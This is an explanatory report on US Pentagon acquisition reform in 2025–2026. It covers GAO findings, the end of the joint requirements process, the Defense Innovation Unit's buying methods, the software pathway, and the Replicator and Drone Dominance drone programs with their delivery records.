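The largest middle tier programs have avoided the joint requirements process and much of the milestone system, yet GAO sees growing evidence that they do not field equipment faster. This suggests that removing approvals does little for a program whose technology isn't ready. The finding may not apply to smaller projects, because GAO's 23 programs are at the expensive end of the roughly 110 active middle tier efforts reported by Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

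### Starting with less

GAO's main remedy is iterative development, which it drew from a study of 14 successful companies. A team first builds and delivers a minimum viable product, the smallest version that users would find worth having, and adds features later.

Suppose the Army wants a drone radio that covers six frequency bands, works at 20 kilometres and resists every known jammer. Under the traditional approach, the requirement includes all of this, and no unit gets a radio until the design meets it. Under the iterative approach, the first radio might cover two bands and get through the jamming that troops face now. Engineers would leave space for new parts and software, and drone pilots would help choose the next improvement. If the enemy changed its jamming halfway through, engineers could design the second version to counter it, while the traditional radio would still have to meet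 a requirement written for the old threat.

The companies also reconsider the case for a product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design of the first version. GAO contrasts this with the Pentagon, which tends to award large development contracts early, partly because a program that does not commit its money quickly may lose it to another program.

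Of the 48 programs GAO questioned, 16 were following or planned to follow the full minimum viable product approach. Forty-five collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved throughout development.

The method has limits for large hardware. A shipyard can't deliver a small submarine and enlarge the hull later, and a nuclear missile has to be safe in its first version. Frequent revisions also leave units with different versions to learn and repair. Even on a submarine, though, a service can set the hull size early and choose the sensors and software later.

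### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department on 20 August 2025 to close JCIDS within 120 days. Some documents date the order to 7 November, when Hegseth cited it in a speech announcing wider reforms. The Pentagon had formally replaced JCIDS by the end of January 2026, according to *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026).

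The services now validate most of their own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council instead ranks the most important military problems, such as protecting bases from drones. A new board chooses some of these problems for study and can recommend using a dedicated reserve to pay for solutions. This links requirements to funding, which the old process largely failed to do.

Bryan Clark and Dan Patt had argued for this change in *The Pentagon should abandon Soviet-era centralized planning*, a DefenseScoop opinion article. They said a central staff cannot predict years ahead what troops will need, and sets performance targets before anyone has tested a prototype. They wanted the services to try several solutions to a current problem and buy more of whatever worked. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was also glad to see the process go, because the council had approved almost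 everything the services proposed.

A senior service official told Breaking Defense that the old review still helped the services check that none of them was buying equipment useless to the others. The official gave the example of small Army drones, which may lack the range commanders in the Pacific need. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel, thought the services had come to use the council to trade support for each other's requirements, but he objected that the new board had no seat for the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the defence strategy.

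The Acquisition Transformation Strategy, part of the reforms Hegseth announced on 7 November 2025, calls for more modular designs, earlier feedback from troops, and testing plans suited to each program's size and type. It also proposes a faster route for combining commercial products, within 24 months of a request, into a complete system for finding and striking targets. It would use technology maturation plans to guide and check middle tier programs.

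The strategy's main organizational change is the portfolio acquisition executives, who can trade performance against cost and time and waive technical standards that neither law nor safety requires. According to *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), a summary of the order by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, they serve for four years, with a possible two-year extension, and are to look for commercial products first, then modifications, and only then new designs.

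The Air Force named its first five portfolio executives in January 2026 and completed the change to 17 portfolios in July. DefenseScoop's *Portfolio executives describe changing roles as Air Force completes acquisition overhaul* (2026) reports that Colonel John Dayton, who leads the portfolio for surveillance and special operations, said he now holds about 85 percent of the available contracting powers in his organization and that contracts take weeks or months less. He also credited the urgency of current operations, so the reorganization may not explain the whole improvement. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army gave its portfolio executives authority to release equipment to units, also in July.

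Saving weeks or months could matter a great deal for a radio, but would barely change a twelve-year average. In June 2026 GAO considered it too soon to see tangible results from the new policies. On 3 December it published another report titled *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, which compared the services' reform plans with the practices of successful companies. The plans give users and other interested groups a say, but do not fully adopt iterative development or let portfolio managers make the necessary trade-offs. GAO attributed these gaps partly to hesitancy within the services about giving managers full authority, and partly to the difficulty of integrating requirements, budgets and acquisition after decades of running them separately.

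### Less oversight of testing

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by more than half, arguing that it duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery. The office oversees realistic trials of weapons and reports the results independently of the people running each program. Former defence officials warned that the Pentagon could lose an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

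The cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In fiscal 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the middle tier pathway, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts. The services can still test the others themselves, but a service that has promised to deliver a weapon on time has a reason to judge the results generously.

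GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The warning is not evidence that the cuts have already caused a weapon to fail.

Lighter testing is easiest to justify for cheap equipment that the military can replace quickly. If a small drone fails on its first mission, its unit can report the fault and the maker can change the next batch. A fault in a fighter or a submarine may take years to correct, and troops with a jammer that doesn't work may wrongly believe they are protected.

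Cutting the test office may also save less time than Hegseth expects. The T-7's delays came largely from extra engineering analysis, unfinished software, and a shortage of spare parts that left too few aircraft available to fly.

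## The Defense Innovation Unit and the software pathway

Two Pentagon routes avoid most of the milestones that a major program goes through. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for military use. The software pathway lets programs release software in small pieces instead of waiting for a complete system. Neither route guarantees that a product will get money for production or that a military organization will adopt it.

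### How DIU buys

The Secretary of Defense created DIU in 2015 and based it in Mountain View, California, to improve the Pentagon's contact with Silicon Valley. At first it mainly built connections, but in 2016 it began running its own competitions through a method called a commercial solutions opening, which GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes step by step.

Suppose the brigade with the jammed radios takes its problem to DIU. Staff first work out what the troops need and whether companies already sell something close to it. They then publish a broad problem statement. DIU might write only that pilots lose control of their drones near jammers, whereas a traditional requirement might list frequency bands and power levels. Companies have about ten days to respond with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides.

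DIU invites the most promising companies to pitch. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, an official guide, the companies give a rough cost and schedule in their pitches and discuss rights to the technical data. DIU then asks the best of them for full proposals, negotiates terms and signs one or more prototype agreements. It aims to complete the pitches, proposals and negotiations in 60 to 90 days.

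Each agreement is an "other transaction", a type of deal generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. A company doesn't need a special accounting system for government work, for instance, which makes the Pentagon a more attractive customer for firms that mostly sell elsewhere. The rules also let DIU change how many companies it funds. DIU received 132 proposals for Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to connect government and commercial communications networks. It could afford only eight awards at first and added more later.

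Companies normally have 12 to 24 months to build and test a prototype. If it succeeds, the Pentagon can give the company a production contract without a new competition, as long as the prototype award was competitive. A defence official explained in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues edict on DOD software acquisition* (2025) that a completely different organization from the one that ordered the prototype can place the production agreement. For example, the Air Force could order a radio that the Army had tested.

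Skipping the second competition saves time but makes the first one more important, because DIU chooses companies before anybody knows how well their products will work or what they will cost in quantity. It can reduce this risk by paying two or more companies to build competing prototypes, though that costs more.

In a project called PRIME, DIU's process went from solicitation to successful prototypes in less than a year. In January 2024 DIU asked companies for small uncrewed boats that the Navy could use as cheap interceptors. Beck (2025), DIU's director at the time, told a House subcommittee in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* that the project led to three awards by the summer. By the end of December officials had signed memos confirming that prototypes had succeeded, which allowed the Navy to begin negotiating for production.

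### Awards and production contracts

GAO found that 85 percent of the prototype agreements DIU signed between fiscal 2016 and 2023 missed its 90-day target for making an award, and that awards took about 172 days on average. The average rose from 137 days in fiscal 2021 to 197 days in fiscal 2023, according to summaries of DIU's annual reports (Edwards 2022; Edwards 2024). DIU kept the target but told GAO that it was an ideal it could not achieve soon.

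One possible reason is the number of companies applying. Proposals more than doubled between fiscal 2021 and 2024, as the table shows, while the number of awards changed little.

| Fiscal year | Proposals received | Prototype awards | Moves to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,116 | 72 | 8 |
| 2022 | About 1,640 | 81 | 17 |
| 2023 | 1,768 | 90 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,436 | 81 | 13 |

By the end of fiscal 2023, DIU had made 450 prototype awards, and 62 of them, or 14 percent, had led to production contracts or agreements. DIU reported a success rate of 51 percent because it counted only projects in which at least one company had completed a prototype. The 14 percent figure understates DIU's success, since many of the 450 prototypes were unfinished and DIU often funds several companies when it expects to need only one. A year later, DIU reported a rate of 56 percent.

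DIU counts a "transition" to production when a successful prototype results in a production or service contract with a government buyer, even if the contract is small and troops have not yet received anything. DIU put the combined ceiling of its transitions up to fiscal 2023 at more than $5.5 billion, compared with about $1.7 billion committed to prototypes. But a ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual orders can be much lower. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, DIU's current director, West (2026), told Congress that the only measure that matters is whether the technology reaches troops. By that standard, DIU's published transition rate overstates its success.

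DIU officials told GAO that a success rate of about half represented a reasonable amount of risk. This is a fair defence, since a unit that tries commercial products in new military roles should expect some to fail, and a rate near 100 percent would suggest that it was choosing only safe projects. But a single success rate doesn't show how many prototypes failed their tests, which still gives the Pentagon useful information, and how many worked but found no buyer, which mostly wastes time.

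GAO also found that DIU could not tell whether its newer strategy was working. In August 2023 DIU had shifted its focus from proving that commercial technology could help to delivering it in large quantities. More than a year later it had no measurable goals. DIU accepted GAO's recommendation to set them, and in May 2026 West promised that DIU would "measure everything".

### Why working prototypes stall

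The Navy wanted to replace the small underwater vehicles it uses to find and identify objects on the ocean floor. Two DIU prototypes were successfully completed in 2019, but the Navy did not sign a production contract for one of them until 2023, about four years later. That vehicle, HII's Remus 300, became the basis of the Navy's Lionfish program, according to Defense Daily's *DIU’s Latest Report Shows Fewer Solutions Transitioned, More Awards Made*. Defense News (2024) reported that the contract was worth up to $350 million, the largest to come out of DIU's work up to then.

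Money is one reason for such gaps. DIU's partners in the services and other agencies paid more than 90 percent of the cost of its prototypes up to fiscal 2023. A partner that can find research money for a prototype may have no procurement money to buy the resulting product.

A radio that passed its final test in October 2024, for instance, would normally have missed the fiscal 2026 budget and then been delayed by the fiscal 2027 stopgap. Its maker would have gone more than two years without a production order while paying its engineers. To avoid the wait, the service would have had to budget for production before it knew whether the radio worked, and take the money from something else.

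DIU now looks for a buyer earlier. GAO found that in five of the six projects it examined, DIU had identified a possible route to production before signing the prototype agreements. DIU went ahead with one of these, a set of tools that use publicly available data to help troops find targets, because its partner had already planned funding for production. The prototype was finished in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement in November 2024. There was still a delay despite the early planning, but it was much shorter than the Navy's.

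A product also needs a program office to order spares, train users and pay for updates for years. The troops who tested a prototype can't easily take over this work. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* notes that American combat units receive money for pay, operations and maintenance, but not for buying their own weapons or equipment, which many Ukrainian units can do. A program office may also have little reason to adopt a product that competes with one it already manages. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 25 of the 45 costliest programs with critical technologies did not work with any innovation organization, a category that includes DIU, national laboratories and universities.

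Security rules delay other products. Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant an "authority to operate", formally accepting its security risks. A company may also need cleared staff, access to a classified workspace and time on a military test range, which large defence contractors usually have but start-ups often lack. DIU has tried to help by lending companies part-time security officers and funding shared classified workspaces. In 2024 the Pentagon also published a guide to help its organizations accept each other's security approvals. Two years later, West still listed the authority to operate among the main obstacles, which suggests that the guide had not solved the problem.

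A small Army drone shows how much difference available money can make. In June 2023 the Army approved a requirement for a drone that infantry companies could use to scout and find targets. In March 2024 Congress gave DIU a new $589 million budget line for fielding, which could pay for development, testing and procurement. DIU spent $15 million of its flexible money to help the Army test and field its drones, and the Army announced its chosen suppliers in September 2024.

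Beck testified that the Army went from idea to first fielding in six months. Those six months can't have started when the requirement was approved, because the Army took about 15 months from then to announce suppliers. A start in March 2024, when DIU received the money, fits much better. If so, DIU's money let the Army move quickly once it arrived, but the six-month figure excludes the nine months before that.

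The $15 million was only enough to begin equipping companies, and the Army had to put the drones into its own later budgets to equip many more. DIU's budget line for fielding was also small, equal to about a third of one percent of the Pentagon's procurement appropriation for fiscal 2026.

### The software pathway

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published the study *Software Is Never Done*. The board argued that the Pentagon was buying software as if it were hardware, with one long development followed by maintenance, even though good software keeps changing for as long as people use it. It recommended a separate acquisition pathway for software and a single kind of appropriation to pay for it. Congress ordered the pathway in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, but has so far tried the single appropriation only as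 a pilot for selected programs.

Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), a program starts in a planning phase, in which future users help write a short statement of what they need. The program manager estimates the cost, plans contracts and testing, and negotiates a user agreement, which commits military units to provide people who will try the software and comment on it. The agreement settles who decides which features come first and whether a release is ready for use. A senior official then approves the move to the execution phase.

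In the execution phase, developers build a minimum viable product and show it to users. If it isn't good enough for real operations, they add what is missing. The program must deliver a usable first release within a year of first committing money to software development, and new features at least once a year after that. Security fixes can come sooner. Users also assess every year whether the software is worth its cost.

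The pathway exempted programs from JCIDS, the joint requirements process. That exemption became less valuable once the Pentagon closed JCIDS, but software programs still benefit from not counting as major programs, however much they cost.

The one-year deadline starts when officials first commit money for development, so it excludes the wait for that money and any earlier planning. The rule is also looser for software built into a weapon, because yearly releases only have to reach a realistic test environment until the military accepts the weapon itself for use. If the brigade's radio were a new design that took four years to develop, its software could meet every deadline during those years without any drone pilot using it.

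A program can meet the software pathway's minimum with one release a year, which would also be far too slow against jamming that changes every two months. The rules encourage programs to deliver more often, and Beck told Congress that the Pentagon needed to be able to update many of its systems within weeks or even days.

### The 2025 order and who has followed it

On 6 March 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to treat the pathway as the preferred route for all software development, in weapons and business systems. His order, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), also made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default way to find and pay software companies. A senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the pathway by itself had done nothing to introduce commercial developers to military programs.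 DIU's methods were supposed to make those introductions.

Programs already delivering software did not have to switch to the software pathway at once. Under Defense Acquisition University guidance, they should plan to move at the next convenient point, such as the end of a contract or a production decision, and senior officials should demand a reason from any program that stays off the pathway. The guidance also allows programs to buy some hardware this way. A drone built from existing hardware can go through the pathway entirely, but a program that needs custom hardware has to develop that part on another route.

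Few of the most expensive programs have adopted the software pathway. GAO found none using it in its 2025 assessment and three in July 2026, out of 51 that reported using modern software methods. The three were the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle, a ground system for missile-warning satellites called FORGE, and a new generation of military GPS receivers. FORGE and the GPS receivers joined the software pathway only after using up their five years on the middle tier pathway. XM30 uses the software pathway for extra features, while its contractors develop the vehicle's built-in software on the middle tier.

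These numbers are weak evidence about the order. GAO counted only the costliest weapon programs, which leaves out smaller projects that consist mainly of software, and the guidance gave existing programs time to move. Three programs, two of which had already spent five years in development, are also too few to show how often the pathway delivers.

The other 48 programs may still release software frequently, because a team can use modern methods on any pathway. GAO doubts that all of them get the full benefit. It found that the requirements rules on other pathways generally don't suit software that changes with each release. Fewer than half of the programs using modern methods had a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together every day.

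Staff shortages make this way of working harder. Frequent releases need testers, contracting officers and engineers who are available all year. Of the 48 programs that GAO questioned about development practices, 37 reported losing staff. One office lost 38 percent of its core personnel in the year to December 2025 and replaced only a third of them.

### Contracting is a small part of the remaining delay

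If DIU had met its 90-day goal in fiscal 2023, the average project would have reached a prototype agreement 107 days sooner. That would have been useful, especially for a drone radio. But a product that misses one budget cycle loses a year, and the Navy's underwater vehicle waited about four years. For products like these, a service could save more time by reserving production money in advance than by signing the prototype agreement faster.

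The software pathway helps most when the military already owns the equipment. A funded program with developers under contract and drone pilots available as testers could release new anti-jamming software for the brigade's existing radios within weeks, often without a new budget line. The software would still need security approval.

Fielding a new radio takes many more steps than fielding software. DIU can help find the radio and prove that it works, but the service still has to fund it and assign it to a program office, and the manufacturer has to build thousands. A company that has made three good prototypes may not have a production line, and it has little reason to pay for one until it expects a large order. DIU's two big drone programs, Replicator and the Drone Dominance Program, were attempts to provide those orders.

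## Replicator and the Drone Dominance Program

Since 2023 the Pentagon has twice promised to field large numbers of drones by a set date. Replicator, announced in August 2023, aimed to put "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems into service within 18 to 24 months. The Drone Dominance Program, which opened to companies in December 2025, is spending $1.1 billion on small attack drones in four rounds, each ending in a delivery deadline. Both times, officials chose suppliers within months, but many of the drones arrived late.

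### How Replicator chose drones and found money

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator in a speech on 28 August 2023. She wanted drones that were cheap enough to lose in combat and numerous enough to help deter China. Replicator had no office of its own. The armed services ran the purchases, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated them.

The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose systems to meet those needs. *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the initiative by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, explains how officials cut this to less than four months. In the usual process, a regional command checks that a drone meets a real need and sends a memo to the Joint Staff, which checks again and forwards it to one of the services. For Replicator, all three could join a secure call and decide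 together. Meanwhile, other staff worked out how many drones each factory could build and which existing contracts the services could use. The services mostly nominated systems they were already developing or buying. Hicks approved the first group in December 2023, and troops began receiving drones late the following spring.

Money was harder to find because the Pentagon had sent Congress its fiscal 2024 request before Replicator existed. Hicks's staff expected the initiative to cost about $1 billion over two years. In February 2024 officials asked to take money from programs that were spending more slowly than planned. Senate appropriators cancelled that spending and moved the money to Replicator's drones in the full-year act, which avoided a slow review by four committees. The act came almost six months late. The following year Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of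 regular defence appropriations.

Replicator received more high-level help than a routine request, such as a brigade's request for a new radio, could expect. Hicks, the department's second most senior official, read weekly reports on its progress, and her colleagues gave Congress several dozen briefings about it. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, published in September 2025, identified early promise in the initiative but left open whether the Pentagon could repeat the process.

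### What Replicator delivered

The 24 months ended in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase at DIU until early that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds" of drones and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

Until then, officials had kept describing Replicator as on schedule, including Hicks in January 2025 and DIU in August. Hicks and Sherman now write that they cannot say whether the goal was met, because they left office in January 2025. The Pentagon probably missed it, since manufacturers would have had to deliver several times as many drones in the last two months as in the whole of the previous year, and no official has announced that they did. In July 2025 Congress provided $500 million for purposes that included "preventing delays in delivery" of such systems,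 which suggests that lawmakers already expected delays. The exact numbers are secret, and a Congressional Research Service report noted that some members of Congress had said they had trouble getting information.

The drones also had to work together, so delivering enough of them was only part of the goal. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems had unfinished designs, that integration was poor, and that the Pentagon lacked software to control large numbers of different drones. A year earlier, Hicks had told an audience that Replicator was not building equipment before its design was done. She may have been right about the drones already in production, but Replicator covered many systems at different stages.

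The missing software was probably the most serious of these problems. A single attack drone is useful without it, but Replicator's larger purpose was to send many types of drone into a contested area together. Replicator bought most of its communications and control software in a second group of purchases, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024. Developers therefore had about a year to connect drones from dozens of companies, some of which were still changing their products.

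Hicks and Sherman put more weight on what came afterwards. They estimate that the July 2025 reconciliation law added between $4 billion and $8 billion for the kinds of drones Replicator bought, and they quote the commander of US forces in the Pacific, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive". They have a point, since a new administration kept the initiative while rejecting much of its predecessor's work. But Hicks and Sherman designed the initiative, and later funding is better evidence that politicians liked the idea than that the first drones worked.

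Replicator shortened the time needed to secure funding and choose what to buy, but it did much less to speed up delivery in large numbers. After two years, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones and had thousands on order. That is fast by its own standards but far too slow for a war in which drones change every few months.

When the two years ended, Replicator's drones moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. The Journal gave delays as one reason for the move. A second initiative, Replicator 2, began in September 2024 to protect bases from small drones. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave its resources to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which he had set up to lead all the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

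### How a Gauntlet works

Hegseth wanted every squad to have small attack drones by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. The Drone Dominance Program is his main way of buying them. Each of its four rounds begins with a contest called a Gauntlet, in which military personnel fly rival drones on realistic missions. Companies with the best scores receive orders, and the contest repeats about every six months.

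About 25 companies brought drones to the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia, in February 2026. Over two weeks the teams made roughly 800 flights, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. DefenseScoop reported that the original plan was to base scores mainly on two attacks, one across 10 kilometres of open ground and one across a kilometre of simulated town, with each drone carrying a dummy payload of at least two kilograms. Pilots' opinions and each company's manufacturing capacity also counted. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) explains that a drone that performed excellently could lose to a weaker one that soldiers found easier to fly.

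Skycutter, a London company, came first with 99.3 points. Neros was second, about 12 points behind. Eleven companies qualified for orders, and higher-ranked companies earned larger orders.

The program publishes how many drones it intends to buy and at what prices before companies compete, so a drone maker seeking money for a production line can show a bank or an investor how much it could win. The process was also quick, taking 11 weeks from the request for proposals on 17 December 2025 to the published results on 6 March 2026. DIU's prototype awards up to fiscal 2023 took an average of about 25 weeks.

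For the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon also tested whether companies could manufacture. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to compete, sets out four stages:

| Stage | What a company had to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Show that its drone met the basic requirements | A place at the qualifier |
| Qualifier | Bring at least 20 drones at its own expense and fly them with its own pilots | A paid order for 120 drones |
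| Production test | Deliver all 120 at least two weeks before the Gauntlet, or forfeit payment | A place in the Gauntlet |
| Gauntlet | Train military pilots for about three days, then let them fly the missions | An order for at least 4,000 drones |

The rules encouraged companies to improve their drones between the qualifier in June and the Gauntlet in late summer. A company whose drone lost its video link in June had about two months to fix the fault before soldiers flew the drone.

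### How many drones arrived

The first round's winners had to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) checked the program's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the contest. The tracker showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 percent, had been delivered.

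Only three companies had finished their deliveries. Neros had delivered 2,400 drones, Ukrainian Defense Drones 2,000 and Griffon Aerospace 1,920. The other eight had delivered 7,120 between them, about half of what they owed.

Some of the delivered drones had not yet been fielded. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as awaiting inspection. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found bad parts or were behind with their work.

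Officials and reporters usually give a higher figure for the first order. "We have ordered 30,000," Travis Metz, DIU's deputy director, said in the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* in June 2026. In September, Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) also put the order at about 30,000. But in June the tracker listed only 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Third-placed Napatree had no order yet, and Perennial Autonomy later took its slot. That replacement probably explains why the total had risen by 2,320 by August, since the increase is close to the 2,400 drones ordered from second-placed Neros.

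The 30,000 figure most likely comes from the plan. In December 2025 the Pentagon intended to have 12 companies build 30,000 drones at $5,000 per drone, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Deltek's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* says each winner would get an order for between 1,400 and 2,500 drones. Twelve maximum orders would total exactly 30,000, but there were only 11 winners, and most of their orders were below the maximum. Neros later earned a bonus order for another 2,000 drones by finishing early. Even if the tracker's total omits that order, adding it brings the total to only about 24,000.

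Hegseth's deadline for equipping every squad was 30 September. Five weeks earlier, 40 percent of the drones on the tracker had not arrived, and the second Gauntlet had not yet led to any orders. It is unclear how many of the remaining 8,880 drones had arrived by early December.

### The ban on Chinese parts

Roblin thinks the most likely cause of the delay is a shortage of parts. An FPV drone needs motors, batteries, a camera, computer chips and a controller that sets the speed of each motor. China makes most of these, cheaply and in enormous numbers. Ukraine and Russia use Chinese parts to build millions of drones a year, but American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones that contain certain parts from China and a few other countries.

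The program's rules are stricter than the law. Officials expected to also exclude drones with motors or batteries from those countries starting in the second round, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon could award just 3 vendors for biggest phase*. Some companies may have switched suppliers early because a drone with Chinese motors could not have competed for the next, larger order.

Skycutter developed the winning drone in the first Gauntlet with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer that makes 123,000 drones a month, and the two companies redesigned it to remove every Chinese part, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). At that rate SkyFall could build the entire American order in less than a week. Despite its proven design and SkyFall's capacity, Skycutter was among the companies that had not finished delivering in August.

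The ban exists because a military dependent on Chinese motors could lose its supply on the first day of a war with China. Officials knew the ban would cause shortages. Owen West, then DIU's new director, and Metz warned in testimony prepared for a Senate hearing in February 2026 that demand for American parts could strain manufacturers. Roblin goes further and argues that the program was designed to create a shortage, to give companies a reason to build parts factories in the United States.

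The Pentagon is therefore using one program both to get drones to squads now and to build an industry that can make them without China, and these aims conflict in the short run. Waiving the ban would have given soldiers more drones by September 2026 but done nothing to build that industry. Much of the first round's delay came from this deliberate choice about suppliers, and faster paperwork would not have removed it, so the comparison with Ukraine is less damning than it looks.

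New supply of drone motors is starting from a low base. The Army opened a motor production line at its Tobyhanna depot in Pennsylvania on 30 June 2026, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which inspects the Pentagon's purchases. Most FPV drones have four motors, so the 60,000 drones planned for the second round would need about 240,000. Neros has managed despite the shortage, but it had specialized in mass-producing FPV drones well before the contest.

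### The second Gauntlet

Forty-nine companies brought 79 designs to the June qualifier in Michigan. Nineteen companies and 23 designs remained for the Gauntlet at Fort Carson, Colorado. Pilots flew 1,858 sorties, more than twice as many as in the first contest.

DIU emphasized range in its announcement. All 11 drones tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10.

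The drones probably improved, but the comparison overstates how much. In the first contest, every drone had to attempt both the long flight and the attack among buildings, so designers had to compromise. In the second, companies could enter a drone for either mission alone. The long-range entrants had also passed a 10-kilometre qualifying flight, which had eliminated the weakest designs.

If the 24 percent figure refers to designs, about six of the roughly 25 in the contest reached 10 kilometres. Eleven companies qualified for orders, so around five of them must have qualified with drones that failed one of the contest's main tests. This makes more sense if the first round was partly a payment to get factories started, but troops will still have to use those drones.

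The results also show the advantage of repeating the contest. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND Reality and Vector won nothing in the first round, but all three finished in the top five of a category in the second. Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones did not finish in the top five of any category in the second round, although they were two of the three companies that had delivered their first orders in full. Under a traditional program, the first winners might have kept the work for a decade. But a company that has just expanded its factory can have no orders six months later, which may make investors more cautious.

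Officials planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. If these orders follow the first round's timetable, the last drones will be due in early 2027. The third Gauntlet should take place around then, and the fourth about six months later. The preliminary plan for the last round was to buy 150,000 drones for $345 million, or $2,300 each, less than half the first round's price. In July 2026, the program also announced a contest for drones that drop bombs, scheduled for October.

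The six months between Gauntlets is very short for the Pentagon, but jamming that changes every two months would change three times in that period. The second round's rules require drones to withstand jamming, and its designers varied the missions so that companies could not prepare for a fixed script. Still, no opposing team spends the months between contests studying the winning drones and building something to stop them, as Russian engineers do with Ukrainian drones. A high score therefore shows that a drone works well now, but not how fast its maker could change the radio after the enemy found a way to jam it. The delivery figures give some reason for concern about that speed, because a redesigned radio needs parts too.

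### Buying during the war with Iran

According to DroneXL (2026), the United States first used American-made one-way attack drones in combat during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, a week before the first Gauntlet's results came out. The region already had a squadron of LUCAS drones, which are American copies of Iran's Shahed. Central Command, which commands US forces in the Middle East, had announced the squadron the previous December.

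The war created urgent demand for defences as well as attack drones. Missiles that cost millions of dollars are an expensive way to shoot down cheap drones, and stocks run down quickly. This increased American interest in Ukraine's interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones in flight. Task Force 401 gave Perennial Autonomy a contract worth up to $500 million for interceptors and attack drones. In June the Army also ordered $68 million worth of larger drones from Griffon to support the war, though Griffon has until the end of March 2027 to deliver them.

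In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year, at a cost of about $782 million. About 19 out of every 20 items were defences. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, and more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The Pentagon described the attack drones as deep-strike weapons, so they are probably not the small FPV drones from the Gauntlets.

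These figures come from the department's press release and count deliveries rather than results. A "counter-drone system" can be anything from a handheld jammer to a radar-guided gun, so 24,000 of them could provide very different levels of protection. Still, delivering that many in less than a year is much better than what Replicator's first phase achieved in two.

The Pentagon moved similarly fast during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman recall that Defense Secretary Robert Gates overrode his senior officials to buy thousands of mine-resistant vehicles for troops there. Casualties among people riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in the Humvees they replaced. GAO credited the program's success to proven technology, few requirements, and a willingness to test and produce at the same time. But the program's former manager in the Marine Corps pointed out that it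 also had an almost unlimited budget and constant support from the top, which most programs could never have. Wartime purchases show how fast the Pentagon can move when leaders put one problem above the rest, but they are a poor guide to how it would handle a dozen such problems at once, or one that had not yet caused any deaths.

### New offices for drones

Responsibility for drones has moved repeatedly since Replicator began.

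| Organization | When it took on the work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| DIU | August 2023 | Coordinated Replicator, and later helped run Drone Dominance |
| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | August 2025 | Leads counter-drone work and took over Replicator 2 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | By September 2025 | Took over Replicator's first phase |
| Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems | 2026 | Buys drones and counter-drone equipment, and now includes Task Force 401 |
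| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | Will bring drone operations under a four-star commander |

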